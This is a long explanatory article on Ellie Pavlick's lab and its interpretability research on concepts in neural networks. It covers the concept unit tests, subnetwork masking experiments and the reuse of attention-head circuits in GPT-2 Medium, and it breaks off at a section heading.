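# Ellie Pavlick's lab and the search for concepts inside neural networks: modular subnetworks, reused circuits and vector arithmetic

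## What Pavlick asks about concepts, and why the lab looks inside the network

Ellie Pavlick is a computer scientist who leads the Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab at Brown University. According to the Davis Institute for AI's profile *Ellie Pavlick* (2026), the lab studies how language works and how people and machines represent concepts, reason and learn. Pavlick earned degrees in economics and saxophone performance before a doctorate in computer science, and she told the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Community Spotlight* (2024) that her interests had since moved through linguistics and cognitive science towards neuroscience. She is also the first director of ARIA, a national institute for trustworthy AI assistants (Brown Alumni Magazine, 2025).

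The lab mainly studies large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Programmers don't set the weights by hand; training adjusts them gradually until the outputs fit the data. Engineers can therefore read all of a model's code and still be unable to say how it arrives at an answer. In the Quanta Magazine podcast *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025), Pavlick compared this to baking, where a cook can follow a recipe, and even replace eggs with mashed banana, without understanding the chemistry.

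If a model uses the word "apple" correctly in every sentence anyone tries, does it have the concept of an apple? In a 2024 Quanta Magazine interview, *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, Pavlick said her group had decided early on that meaning involves concepts, though she admits not everyone agrees. On this view, a speaker needs the concept to mean apple by "apple", whether or not the word ever comes up. So the lab looks for something inside the network that represents apples and ties them consistently to one word. It could be a subset of the weights, an operation on vectors (lists of numbers), or some geometric pattern, but Pavlick requires it to play a causal role in what the model does. The lab studies candidates of this sort in three papers, which cover separable subnetworks (Case one), components that serve several tasks (Case two) and vectors that retrieve a fact when added (Case three).

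Pavlick is wary of broad terms like "meaning" and "understanding". When asked in the 2024 interview whether a model "has meaning", yes or no, she said the question leads the conversation in the wrong direction and that she would rather propose a precise account of a behaviour and test it. In the 2025 podcast she predicted that "understanding" will be split into many smaller concepts that scientists can make precise, one of which might just be being human. She said she had not taken a side. Some philosophers have begun to divide the term this way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "principled understanding" only for a model that stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact mechanism connecting them.

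### The dispute over symbols

These questions go back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against the idea that neural networks could model the mind. They observed that people who understand one thought also understand related ones. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats", for example, also understands "cats chase dogs". They explained this by proposing that thought runs on symbols, discrete parts that stay the same in every combination. Symbolic systems have this property by construction, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) recounts their argument.

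A small calculation shows why the criticism has some merit. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, suppose that a network encodes "dogs" as [2.0, −0.3], "jump" as [0.6, 1.8], and the sentence "dogs jump" as their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Because addition ignores order, a network that worked only this way would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector, and so could not represent who chases whom.

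Later critics applied the argument to language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, draws on an immense database of human utterances but lacks knowledge of which things can properly have which properties. If he is right, a model that handles a new sentence well has probably matched it to patterns stored from training. The critics could also point to documented failures in logical inference and in combining familiar parts in unfamiliar ways.

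In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) took for granted that human cognition requires symbolic structure in some form. Nobody disputes that a neural network could implement symbols, since Fodor and Pylyshyn said so themselves. For Pavlick, the open question was whether a network learns to implement them when nothing in its design or training objective pushes it to. She set aside the question of whether the result would be real symbols or a "mere implementation" as a distraction, because the distinction matters only if the two lead to different predictions about people, and experiments can then decide between them.

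In her article, Pavlick deliberately argued for what she took to be the minority opinion among specialists, but she concluded only that the debate is still "anybody's game". She conceded that nobody had yet shown logical inference at work inside a network, or variable binding, which means keeping a role such as "the one who chases" open for any occupant. She also responded to the objection that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things words refer to. She answered that people learn many words without such contact too. A reader who has never met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, can still refer to her, through a chain of speakers that ends with somebody who has met her.

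By 2025, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, including Pavlick, no longer took symbols in the human mind for granted. They rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level) and the steps and representations it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level). They argue that symbols remain useful for describing the problem. But neural networks now also produce the behaviours that once counted as proof of symbolic steps, so those behaviours can no longer establish that people use such steps. The researchers still see a gap between networks and people in combining known parts, though it is smaller than ever.

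Pavlick's position since then is hard to determine from her statements. The blog post *Ellie Pavlick, (How) Does AI Think?* (2026) transcribes a talk in which she recalls having argued "at various points" that these networks are a neural implementation of a latent symbolic system. The blogger adds that she later backs off from this claim. In the abstract of her August 2025 keynote, Pavlick (2025), *What came first, the sum or the parts?*, she points to a middle ground rather than classing every system as either compositional or not.

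### Why right answers do not settle it

Pavlick gave Rhode Island PBS the example of a model that answers "five" to a question about apples. It may give that answer for the right reason, or because the last sentence it processed with "apples" in it also contained "five", and the answer looks the same either way. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance (what a system does on a given occasion) from competence (the underlying ability). Pavlick uses this distinction in a 2023 article to argue that a model's failures reveal as little about its competence as its successes do.

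Asking the model to explain itself does not help much either. It is trained to produce words that are likely to follow the question, and this training does not require the explanation to match the computation that produced the answer. However, Pavlick said in the podcast that models' explanations were more consistent with their behaviour than she had expected, and that her lab was trying to work out why.

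A cleverer test can rule out some explanations. In one experiment, the lab gave language models the numerical codes for a few colours and asked for the code of another. Because such codes are common in the training data, the researchers shifted all of them, pairing "yellow" with the code for green, for example. The models still tended to produce the correctly shifted code for the new colour, and the largest did so at a rate well above chance, though far from perfectly. They could not have taken those answers from a memorised table, so this is good evidence that they had captured relations between colours. The experiment doesn't show how they represent those relations, or whether a model uses the same representation when it writes about a red apple.

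### Four tests for a concept

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) based their criteria for evidence on five conditions that Fodor said in 1998 anything must meet to be a concept. They dropped the condition that people learn many of their concepts, because hardly anyone doubts that networks learn, and turned the rest into four tests: groundedness, reusability, modularity and causality. They wanted to know whether a network could satisfy a demanding, explicit theory of concepts, but did not claim that Fodor's theory was right.

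The experiments used image models, not language models. Lovering and Pavlick generated pictures of simple shapes and gave them nonsense names. Each of the 18 names stood for one combination of layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (oval, rectangle or polygon) and edge (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for instance, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They tested five networks, three of which had already been trained on large image collections.

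Groundedness means that the right features of the world control the label. If a dax differs from a "blick" only in having ovals where the blick has rectangles, then changing the shapes, and nothing else, should change the name. The networks got about 98% of such cases right. Lovering and Pavlick then made the task harder by pairing each name with a particular colour in most of the training pictures. When 99% of daxes were red, for example, the pretrained networks still scored 75% on pictures that broke the colour pattern, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

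Reusability means that a concept stays the same wherever it appears, so "vertical" in a picture of ovals should be the same "vertical" as in a picture of rectangles. To test this, the researchers used a probe, a small classifier that learns to read one feature from the network's internal vectors. They trained it to recognize layouts using some of the names and tested it on others. After training on 15 names, it did well on the remaining three. Even when it had seen each layout with only one combination of shape and edge, it scored around 75%.

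A concept is modular only if one part can be removed while the others stay intact. If layout is removed from the representation of a dax, "oval" and "clean" should remain. Lovering and Pavlick removed a feature by finding the direction in the vectors that best separated its values and erasing the differences along it. Afterwards, their probes could mostly no longer detect the removed feature but could still detect the other two. In the harder setting, where the tools had been trained on each feature in only one context, removing a feature sometimes damaged the others too.

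All five networks failed the causality test, which requires a network to use the representation that the probe has found. Daxes and "slups" differ only in layout, so a network without its layout information should be unable to tell them apart but still able to tell daxes from blicks. The networks still distinguished layouts far above chance, so the part of the system that assigned the names evidently had access to layout information that the probe could no longer find.

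Lovering and Pavlick offered two explanations for this. The networks may store "horizontal ovals" as a unit separate from "horizontal" and "oval", and use that unit to name the picture. That would count against Fodor's view that the whole gets its content from its parts, unless activating the whole also activates the parts. Or the removal may have failed. The method erases only information that a straight-line boundary can pick out, the main results come from a single pass, and the researchers applied it only to the networks' final output. Further passes did not help, because they degraded every feature together. Examining the earlier layers was also inconclusive. The networks recognised parts before wholes, as hoped, but their errors on wholes did not match their errors on parts picture by picture. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the networks or the removal method caused the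 failure.

Even passing all four cleanly would not have fully answered Fodor. Naming a dax requires only a conjunction of features, whose order doesn't matter, so the experiment doesn't test relations in which order does matter, such as who chases whom.

### What there is to change inside a language model

The causality result also shows why the lab emphasizes intervention so much. A probe can find information that a network carries but never uses. Ablation, which means removing or blanking a component to see which abilities suffer, gives stronger evidence because it changes the network itself. But blanking a component can feed the rest of the network numbers unlike any it received in training, and an ability may then fail for reasons that have little to do with the component's normal function.

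This kind of research, called mechanistic interpretability, aims to explain a trained network's behaviour by identifying the internal mechanisms that produce it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative, relying more on human judgement of experiments than on mathematical laws.

A recent intervention by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues bears directly on the problem of word order. They tested whether language models pair each word with a role, such as subject or object, before adding anything up. They gave every word a vector *f* and every role a vector *r*, multiplied each pair into a grid of numbers (the tensor product, *f* ⊗ *r*), summed the grids, and passed the total through one linear transformation, *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*. They fitted this formula to a model's internal vectors, then replaced those vectors with the formula's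 output, and the model's behaviour barely changed. They found such structure in seven language models and could also edit it. After they moved "clever" from the subject's slot to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the sentence had described a clever lawyer. Lovering and Pavlick had looked for this sort of causal evidence in image models and not found it.

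Nearly all current language models are transformers, and readers need to know some of their parts to follow the later experiments. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and the running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

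Attention heads and feedforward networks (FFNs, which some papers call MLPs) do the adding. Attention heads move information from one position to another. In "the apple fell because it was ripe", for example, a head can carry information about "apple" to the position of "it". FFNs transform the vector at one position without using the vectors at other positions. A circuit is a set of such components, and the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour.

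GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model from OpenAI that appears in Cases two and three, has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. That makes 384 heads, few enough for a researcher to switch off each one in turn.

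## Case one: does a network split a task into separate parts?

Lovering and Pavlick's image models failed the causality test, but it was unclear whether the networks or the removal method was at fault. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested more directly whether a network that learns a two-part task keeps the parts separate. They deleted weights from the network itself, without using a probe.

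They call each part a subroutine, meaning a simple yes-or-no rule. In their terms, a network has structural compositionality if it computes each subroutine in its own subnetwork (a subset of its weights) and can lose one subnetwork while keeping the ability that depends on the other. A network could also solve the task without this division, for example by comparing each new input with a stored template. It would then have learned only the combination.

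Most earlier studies of compositionality tested networks' behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts, and the networks usually failed. Lepori and colleagues argue that such failures reveal little about a network's internal structure. For example, a system might represent colour and shape separately but start out assigning blue things a very low probability. Shown a blue circle, it may well answer "red circle". Conversely, finding separate parts in a network doesn't show that it will generalise well.

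### How to find a subroutine and remove it

The paper's main example is a task called Inside-Contact. The network is given four images with two shapes each. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth image breaks this rule, and the network has to pick it out, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The two subroutines are Inside (is one shape inside the other?) and Contact (do the shapes touch?).

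The researchers first train a network on the full task and freeze its weights. They then define a second task in which only Inside matters and contact varies freely. They find the weights that perform this second task by training a mask, which assigns each weight a one to keep it or a zero to delete it.

With millions of weights, nobody can try every mask. Lepori and colleagues therefore used continuous sparsification, a technique that other researchers had developed for shrinking networks. It gives each weight an adjustable number *s* and looks for the values of *s* that minimise

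*L*(*M*(·; *w* ⊙ σ(β*s*))) + λ‖σ(β*s*)‖₁

Here *M* is the network, *w* stands for its frozen weights, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its own mask value. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term, *L*, is the error on the Inside task. The second is the sum of the mask values multiplied by a small constant λ (10⁻⁸), which penalises keeping unnecessary weights.

The number β turns this soft mask into a hard one. If *s* is 0.05 and β is 1, the mask value is about 0.51, so the weight keeps about half its value. Training raises β step by step to 200, and by then the same *s* gives a mask value above 0.9999, while an *s* of −0.05 gives one below 0.0001. After 90 passes through the data, the researchers keep the weights with positive *s* and delete the rest.

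Two sets of test examples then show what the subnetwork can do. In both, three images follow the full rule. In the target set, the odd image fails only on Inside, and in the other set it fails only on Contact. The researchers test the subnetwork on both sets, then flip the mask, so that the subnetwork disappears and everything else stays, and test what remains. The accuracies in this table are invented to show how to read the results:

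| | Target set (Inside) | Other set (Contact) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts: subnetwork alone | 95% | 30% | +65 |
| Separate parts: network without it | 35% | 90% | −55 |
| Entangled parts: subnetwork alone | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Entangled parts: network without it | 40% | 41% | −1 |

A network with separate parts should produce a positive difference in the first test and a negative one in the second. A difference near zero in the second test is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because both abilities may have collapsed, or both may have survived because the network had a backup.

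### Results for images and sentences

Lepori and colleagues applied this procedure to ResNet50, an image network with 50 layers; Wide ResNet50, a version with wider layers; and BERT-Small, a text model with four layers. They also tried a vision transformer (ViT), but dropped it because it never learned the tasks well enough. It reached at most 86% on one task and 54% on the other two.

The image networks learned three rules, each combining two of Inside, Contact and Number (whether an image has the right number of shapes). BERT-Small picked the odd sentence out of four. One of its rules concerned subject-verb agreement, where the odd sentence might be "the picture by the ministers interest people". The other concerned reflexive anaphora, the agreement between a word like "themselves" and the noun it refers to. For each task, the researchers trained three copies of the network from different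 random starting points, and three masks per subroutine for each copy.

They trained the networks without dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, because dropout makes a network more resistant to losing a subnetwork. This is sensible for an experiment, but it makes the tested networks easier to take apart than many in practical use.

The first test came out as expected everywhere. For all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, the subnetwork did significantly better on its own subroutine than on the other one. The removal test was less consistent, with a significant difference in only eight of the 16. In the image networks, these were the subroutines whose removal did selective damage:

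| Task | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside-Contact | neither | Contact |
| Inside-Number | both | neither |
| Number-Contact | Contact | Contact |

In BERT-Small, both subroutines passed for reflexive anaphora, but only the subject passed for subject-verb agreement.

Neuroscientists would want both subroutines to pass. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) describe double dissociation as the field's gold standard: damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. If only one removal is selective, one ability may simply be more fragile than the other. Only two of the eight pairings of network and task, Inside-Number in ResNet50 and reflexive anaphora in BERT-Small, meet the double-dissociation standard. With three copies of each network, the statistics are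 weak, so the test may have missed separate parts in the other six. Even so, the Pavlick lab's conclusion that models "often" exhibit structural compositionality seems generous.

On the Number-Contact task, Lepori and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 computes Contact in a small, modular subnetwork and spreads Number more diffusely. The mask sizes in their appendix don't fit the word "small". In two of the three networks, the Contact masks kept between 6 and 8.2 million weights, while the Number masks kept fewer than 700,000. Contact still looks separable in these networks.

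The masks vary widely in size. One Contact mask kept 8.1 million of the 19.4 million weights it could choose from, or 42%. The smallest ResNet50 mask, for Inside, kept 94,253 of 26.5 million, or less than half a percent, but it came from a network that reached only 75.9% on Inside-Contact, below the paper's 90% threshold. Among the Inside-Contact networks that learned the task, the smallest mask kept 140,762 weights.

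If the subnetworks are real, repeated searches should find roughly the same weights. The researchers checked this in one ResNet50 trained on Inside-Number. They divided the number of weights that the masks share by the number that appear in any of them. The three Inside masks were nearly identical, scoring 0.96 or higher in every layer. The three Number masks agreed much less, at 0.13 to 0.52. The overlap between the two subroutines was lower still, at 0.03 to 0.32.

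Part of that last gap, though, comes from how the score is calculated. For each subroutine, the researchers compared only the weights that all three of its masks shared. The Number masks share few weights, and a small set cannot score high against a much larger one, even if the larger set contains all of it.

Pretraining helped in language but not in vision. BERT-Small networks pretrained on general text showed clearer separation than those trained from scratch, and the search gave more consistent results across runs. ResNet50 networks pretrained on the task images showed no such benefit. The two kinds of pretraining used different methods and very different data, so the comparison can't show whether language itself makes the difference.

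### Would a random network look the same?

Choosing which weights to keep is a powerful form of training, even though a mask can't change any weight. Earlier work had found subnetworks that perform well inside networks with random weights. So a mask might create an Inside detector in a network that never had one.

To check, Lepori and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks and found subnetworks that computed one subroutine and not the other. For ResNet50, the subnetwork scores of trained and untrained networks did not differ significantly on any of the six subroutines. Finding a working subnetwork in a trained ResNet50 is therefore almost no evidence that the network uses it, so the case for structural compositionality depends on the removal test.

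On that test, trained networks differed significantly from random ones for all four language subroutines and for three of the six ResNet50 subroutines: Inside and Number in the Inside-Number task, and Contact in the Number-Contact task. They did not differ significantly for either subroutine of Inside-Contact, the task the paper uses to explain its idea.

The language results look better here than before because the verb subroutine now passes too. This is partly because the random BERT-Small networks, without the subnetwork, often did better on the subroutine it was supposed to compute. A trained network could therefore differ from them significantly without showing much selective damage of its own.

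The control has two further weaknesses. For each trained network and subroutine, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of masking settings and kept the one with the largest removal effect on a validation set. They then used these settings on the random networks without running a separate search for them, which favours the trained networks. The final scores do come from fresh masks and separate test examples, so the effects are unlikely to be pure luck.

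The other weakness is that a random ResNet50 can't do the task even when intact. When the researchers removed a subnetwork from one, accuracy fell to chance on both sets, but it is hard to see how the remaining random weights could have done better. A harder test would be to delete an equally large random set of weights from the trained network. The team used a control of this kind in its next paper.

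There is better evidence that the search technique finds structure where it exists. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) adapted the technique to switch off activations instead of weights, and tried it on small transformers compiled from written programs, so they knew exactly which neurons each program used. The method recovered all of them. This result doesn't show what the method finds when a network has no separate parts.

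The method also tests only for subroutines that the researchers have named in advance. If a network divided Inside-Contact differently, for example by the number of edges that cross, these tests would classify it as entangled. A network might also keep its parts separate in a way that deleting individual components cannot reveal. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, on 11 simple cognitive tasks, then tried to separate two that have no computation in common. In one type of network, removing individual units produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00). When they looked for combinations of units instead, the score rose to 0.47, so the two tasks did have separate mechanisms, but these did not correspond to individual units.

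### Separate parts that the network does not reuse

For Fodor, a concept must also be reusable, and *Break It Down* doesn't test this. Each task has its own network, so the experiments can't show whether the Inside detector from one task is also used in another.

An earlier study, *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020), also trained masks on frozen networks. When a network learned both addition and multiplication, it used partly different weights for each, especially in the middle layers. The researchers then trained networks to add *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. Discouragingly, the networks learned addition separately for each pair instead of learning it once and using it for both. After the researchers deleted every weight that the first sum needed, a simple feedforward network still got 94% of the second sums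 right, and a recurrent one got essentially all of them right.

Csordás and colleagues concluded that whether a network shares weights between tasks depends more on whether the tasks share inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks are. They suspect that networks fail to reuse weights because routing data is difficult. To reuse an adder, a network must bring different numbers to it in the same format. This is hard for ordinary networks to learn because the same weights must both move and transform the data.

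They found a similar pattern on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must turn into a sequence of moves. They trained networks on all kinds of commands, then kept only the weights needed for some of them. The reduced networks did badly on the other commands, even though these follow the same rules. Some weights were apparently specific to particular combinations.

Lepori and colleagues reply that this study never looked for a subnetwork that computes a general operation such as "repeat". That is true, but they didn't find one that works across tasks in their own experiments either. The two studies suggest that a network can have separate parts and still learn the same part several times.

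Mondorf and colleagues found more sharing in a transformer trained on ten ways of editing a string of symbols. The circuits for some operations, such as repeating a string, could also copy one, which makes sense because repeating involves copying. The researchers could also merge two circuits to perform operations that neither circuit handled alone. However, all ten operations used the same inputs and outputs, and Csordás and colleagues would expect sharing in that case.

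### From whole tasks to single variables

In *Break It Down*, a mask has to make the network give the right answer to a whole task. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) uses masks to look for a single step in a longer computation. For instance, a model may identify the subject as plural before it writes "are" after "the keys to the cabinet".

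Circuit probing examines one attention or feedforward block at a time. The researchers choose a variable, such as whether a word is singular or plural, and train a mask over the block's neurons so that its outputs form a separate group for each value. They take one example from each group and check whether each new output lies closest to the example that shares its value. If so, they delete the circuit and see whether the model's behaviour suffers.

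They first tried this on tiny transformers that did arithmetic with remainders. One had learned to compute *a*² − *b*², which a network could also work out as (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*). Circuit probing recovered *a*² and −*b*² with 99% accuracy but *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* with only 1%, so the model evidently worked from the squares. Deleting the circuit for either term reduced the model's accuracy to less than 1%.

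Another experiment shows why circuit probing is more informative than an ordinary probe. A model learned to compute *a*² + *b*, which doesn't require *b*². Ordinary probes could still read *b*² perfectly from the model's vectors, because the vectors contained *b*. Circuit probing had 54.9% accuracy on *b*², where chance was 50%.

The researchers also tested for reuse by training one model on two tasks. Both tasks needed a variable computed from *a*, and each also needed a variable of its own. Deleting the circuit for the shared variable left the model with less than 4% accuracy on both tasks. Deleting the circuit for one task's own variable ruined that task but left the other with 28% or 48% accuracy, depending on which task's circuit was deleted. So the model reused one computation and kept the others partly separate. This doesn't contradict Csordás and colleagues, because *a* was at the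 same place in the input for both tasks.

In the attention block of layer 6 of the language model GPT-2 Small, the researchers found one circuit for subject-verb agreement and another for reflexive anaphora. Deleting either circuit made the model substantially worse at the corresponding kind of agreement. Deleting random sets of the same number of neurons, a control that *Break It Down* lacked, did not. The effect also held for longer sentences than those used to find the circuits. Although both circuits track whether a noun is singular or plural, they overlapped very little.

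An earlier step looks more like a shared part. In phrases such as "the farmer near the parents", Lepori and colleagues searched for a circuit that registers the number of the last noun, "parents". They found one in the first feedforward block. Deleting it reduced accuracy on subject-verb agreement nearly to chance, although the verb agrees with "farmer". The model seems to use the same neurons to register the number of both nouns. Some of this reuse is built into a transformer, because its feedforward blocks apply the same weights at every position, so it doesn't have to learn the routing that the simpler networks failed to learn.

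In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the method found a circuit for reflexive anaphora in layer 7, but none whose removal did much damage to subject-verb agreement. The researchers suspect that several blocks compute the subject's number redundantly. If so, deleting one circuit at a time won't reveal the computation, and this problem may well get worse in bigger models. They warn that circuit probing can show that a model performs a computation, but not that it doesn't.

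### Does separation help with new combinations?

*Break It Down* leaves open how structural compositionality relates to generalisation. Later work suggests that separate parts can help, at least when engineers build them in. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares three small networks that learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs. The network with a separate module for each input also gave good answers for input combinations outside its training range, where a fully connected network and one with a narrow middle layer did much worse. However, this is a toy problem with an obvious way to divide it, and ordinary training doesn't tell a network how to divide a task.

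In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small transformers to translate English sentences into Japanese, leaving the networks to find their own solution. In training, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". The test sentences attached such phrases to indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The full network translated 47% of the test sentences correctly. Using a mask, they found a subnetwork that translated 91% correctly.

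The gap is striking, but the researchers searched for the mask using examples of the new sentence type, which the network had not been trained on. The subnetwork also did not rely only on grammar. When the researchers erased the information about which phrase modifies the indirect object, its accuracy fell but stayed above zero. If the subnetwork had been applying a grammatical rule, its accuracy should have fallen to zero. Part of its success came from another strategy, which it learned early in training. A network can thus contain a part that handles new combinations fairly well and still fail at them because the rest of the network interferes.

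Networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often make mistakes when it appears as an object, even though their internal vectors seem to combine words and roles systematically. McCoy and colleagues, whose edits moved "clever" from one noun to another, suggest a different explanation, which is that training may create this systematic structure only for the combinations it covers. Training would then not require the network to extend the structure to "hedgehog" as an object. They have not tested this idea in transformers.

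## Case two: does a language model reuse the same components for different tasks?

Finding a circuit takes a lot of work, and each circuit explains one behaviour. If a language model had a separate circuit for every task, a complete list of them would be about as hard to understand as the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model reuses components by comparing the circuits for two tasks that look unrelated. The comparison is also relevant to Fodor's condition that a concept be reusable, for which the networks in Case one provided only limited evidence.

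In the first task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school, and then has to complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for this task. In the second task, Colored Objects, the model has to name the colour of one object in a list. GPT-2 Small does this badly, so the Pavlick lab traced the circuits for both tasks in GPT-2 Medium instead.

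### Path patching

To find out which heads matter, the researchers need a second prompt (B) that differs as little as possible from the first prompt about Matthew and Robert (A). Prompt B is the same except that Matthew gives the ring, so the right answer is "Robert".

The simplest experiment is to run the model on B, replace one head's output with the output it had on A, and see whether the model shifts towards "Matthew". The researchers measure this shift in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before it converts them to probabilities. But if the answer shifts, the head may have affected it directly or by changing what later heads did. Path patching separates these routes by running the model four times:

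1. Run the model on A and store every component's output.
2. Do the same for B.
3. Run B again, but give the head under study (the sender) its stored output from A. Hold the later heads at their stored B values, except for one chosen set (the receivers), which recompute their values. Store these new values.
4. Run B once more, inserting only the receivers' new values, and measure how the logits change.

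The researchers first looked for heads that affect the final logits directly. They then made those heads the receivers, looked for the heads that affect them, and continued backwards. In the two main tasks they patched only attention heads and let the FFNs recompute each time. An effect that passes through an FFN therefore counts as direct, and the resulting circuits contain no FFNs.

### Two circuits, head by head

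An attention head divides its attention among the current and earlier tokens and takes more information from the tokens that receive more attention. Researchers name heads by layer and number, so 15.14 is head 14 in layer 15.

The IOI circuit starts by detecting that "Robert" occurs twice. At the second "Robert", duplicate token heads attend to the first one. Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly, by attending to the word after the first "Robert", where a previous token head has already copied information about that name.

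Inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) use this information at the end of the sentence to add a signal to the residual stream that lowers the mover heads' attention to "Robert". The mover heads, such as 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5, copy whichever name they attend to into the prediction, so they now mostly copy "Matthew".

GPT-2 Medium also has a negative mover head, 19.1, which makes the token it attends to less likely. Heads of this type make the right answer less likely in GPT-2 Small, but 19.1 attends to the second "Robert" and contributes more to the right answer than any other head. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in all 1,000 test sentences.

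A Colored Objects prompt contains one solved example followed by a new question, such as "On the table, there is a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter. What color is the pencil?" GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Its circuit for this task also starts with duplicate token and induction heads, which detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and ends with mover heads, mostly the same ones as before. Head 15.14 accounts for 28% of the model's preference for the right colour, and head 16.15 for another 13%.

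The circuits differ in the middle, where Colored Objects relies on content gatherer heads (mainly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) instead of inhibition heads. From the end of the prompt, these attend to "pencil" and "color" in the question, and their output steers the mover heads towards the right colour. The repetition therefore helps the model select a word, rather than rule one out as in the IOI circuit. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers left it at 49.9%.

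The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects too, but they don't help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, without favouring the wrong answers. Replacing their output increased the model's preference for the right answer by 1–3%. The negative mover head attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which usually means a head is idle.

### What the 78% figure means

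For each task, the researchers kept the top 2% of heads at each step of path patching. Of the 32 heads that appear in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) appear in both. The IOI circuit has four more (three inhibition heads and the negative mover), and the Colored Objects circuit has three more (the content gatherers).

Random sets of 29 and 28 heads, drawn from the model's 384, would share about two. Chance is a weak comparison, though, because heads that detect repetition or copy words are probably useful for many kinds of text. Two other tasks in the paper's appendix give a better one. In Greater Than, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In World Capitals, it completes sentences like "The capital of France is", a kind of recall covered in Case three.

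The paper calculates these overlaps differently from the 78%. It includes FFNs and divides the number of shared components by the number in the new task's circuit alone. The last column of the table shows the overlaps when the denominator is the number of distinct components in the two circuits combined.

| Circuits compared | Shared components | Overlap in the paper | Overlap out of either circuit |
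|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and Colored Objects | 25 | 78% | 78% |
| Greater Than and Colored Objects | 4 | 22% | 10% |
| Greater Than and IOI | 3 | 17% | 7% |
| World Capitals and each main task | 4 | 25% | 10% |

The overlap between the two main tasks is much higher than the others, although including FFNs makes the comparison imperfect. The lab had studied Colored Objects before and chose it because solving it seemed to require a similar strategy, so 78% isn't typical of two tasks picked at random. The researchers also warn that there is no settled rule for deciding which components belong to a circuit, so the exact percentage depends on the rule they use.

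### Repairing the weaker circuit

If the inhibition heads help with IOI but receive a poor signal in Colored Objects, a better signal should improve accuracy on Colored Objects. The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

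This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers specified which colours were wrong, and identifying them is most of the task. The negative mover head also lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers was bound to help.

The mover heads, which the researchers did not change, provide better evidence. If they work as they do in the IOI circuit, they should attend less to the wrong colours. On the 496 examples the model originally answered correctly, their attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among all the heads the researchers left unchanged, those with the largest original effect on the logits tended to gain the most (a rank correlation of 0.69). This suggests that the inhibition and mover heads work as a unit that can handle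 colours as well as names.

Merullo and colleagues suspect that a bottleneck keeps GPT-2 Medium from using this unit on its own. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information about which object matters may reach the inhibition heads too late.

The overlap in specific heads also shrinks in larger versions of the model. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. There was more overlap in what the heads did. Of GPT2-XL's ten most important IOI heads, four acted as mover heads and one as a negative mover head in both tasks. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job, in which case counting identical heads would underestimate how similar its circuits are.

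### How inhibition heads reach mover heads

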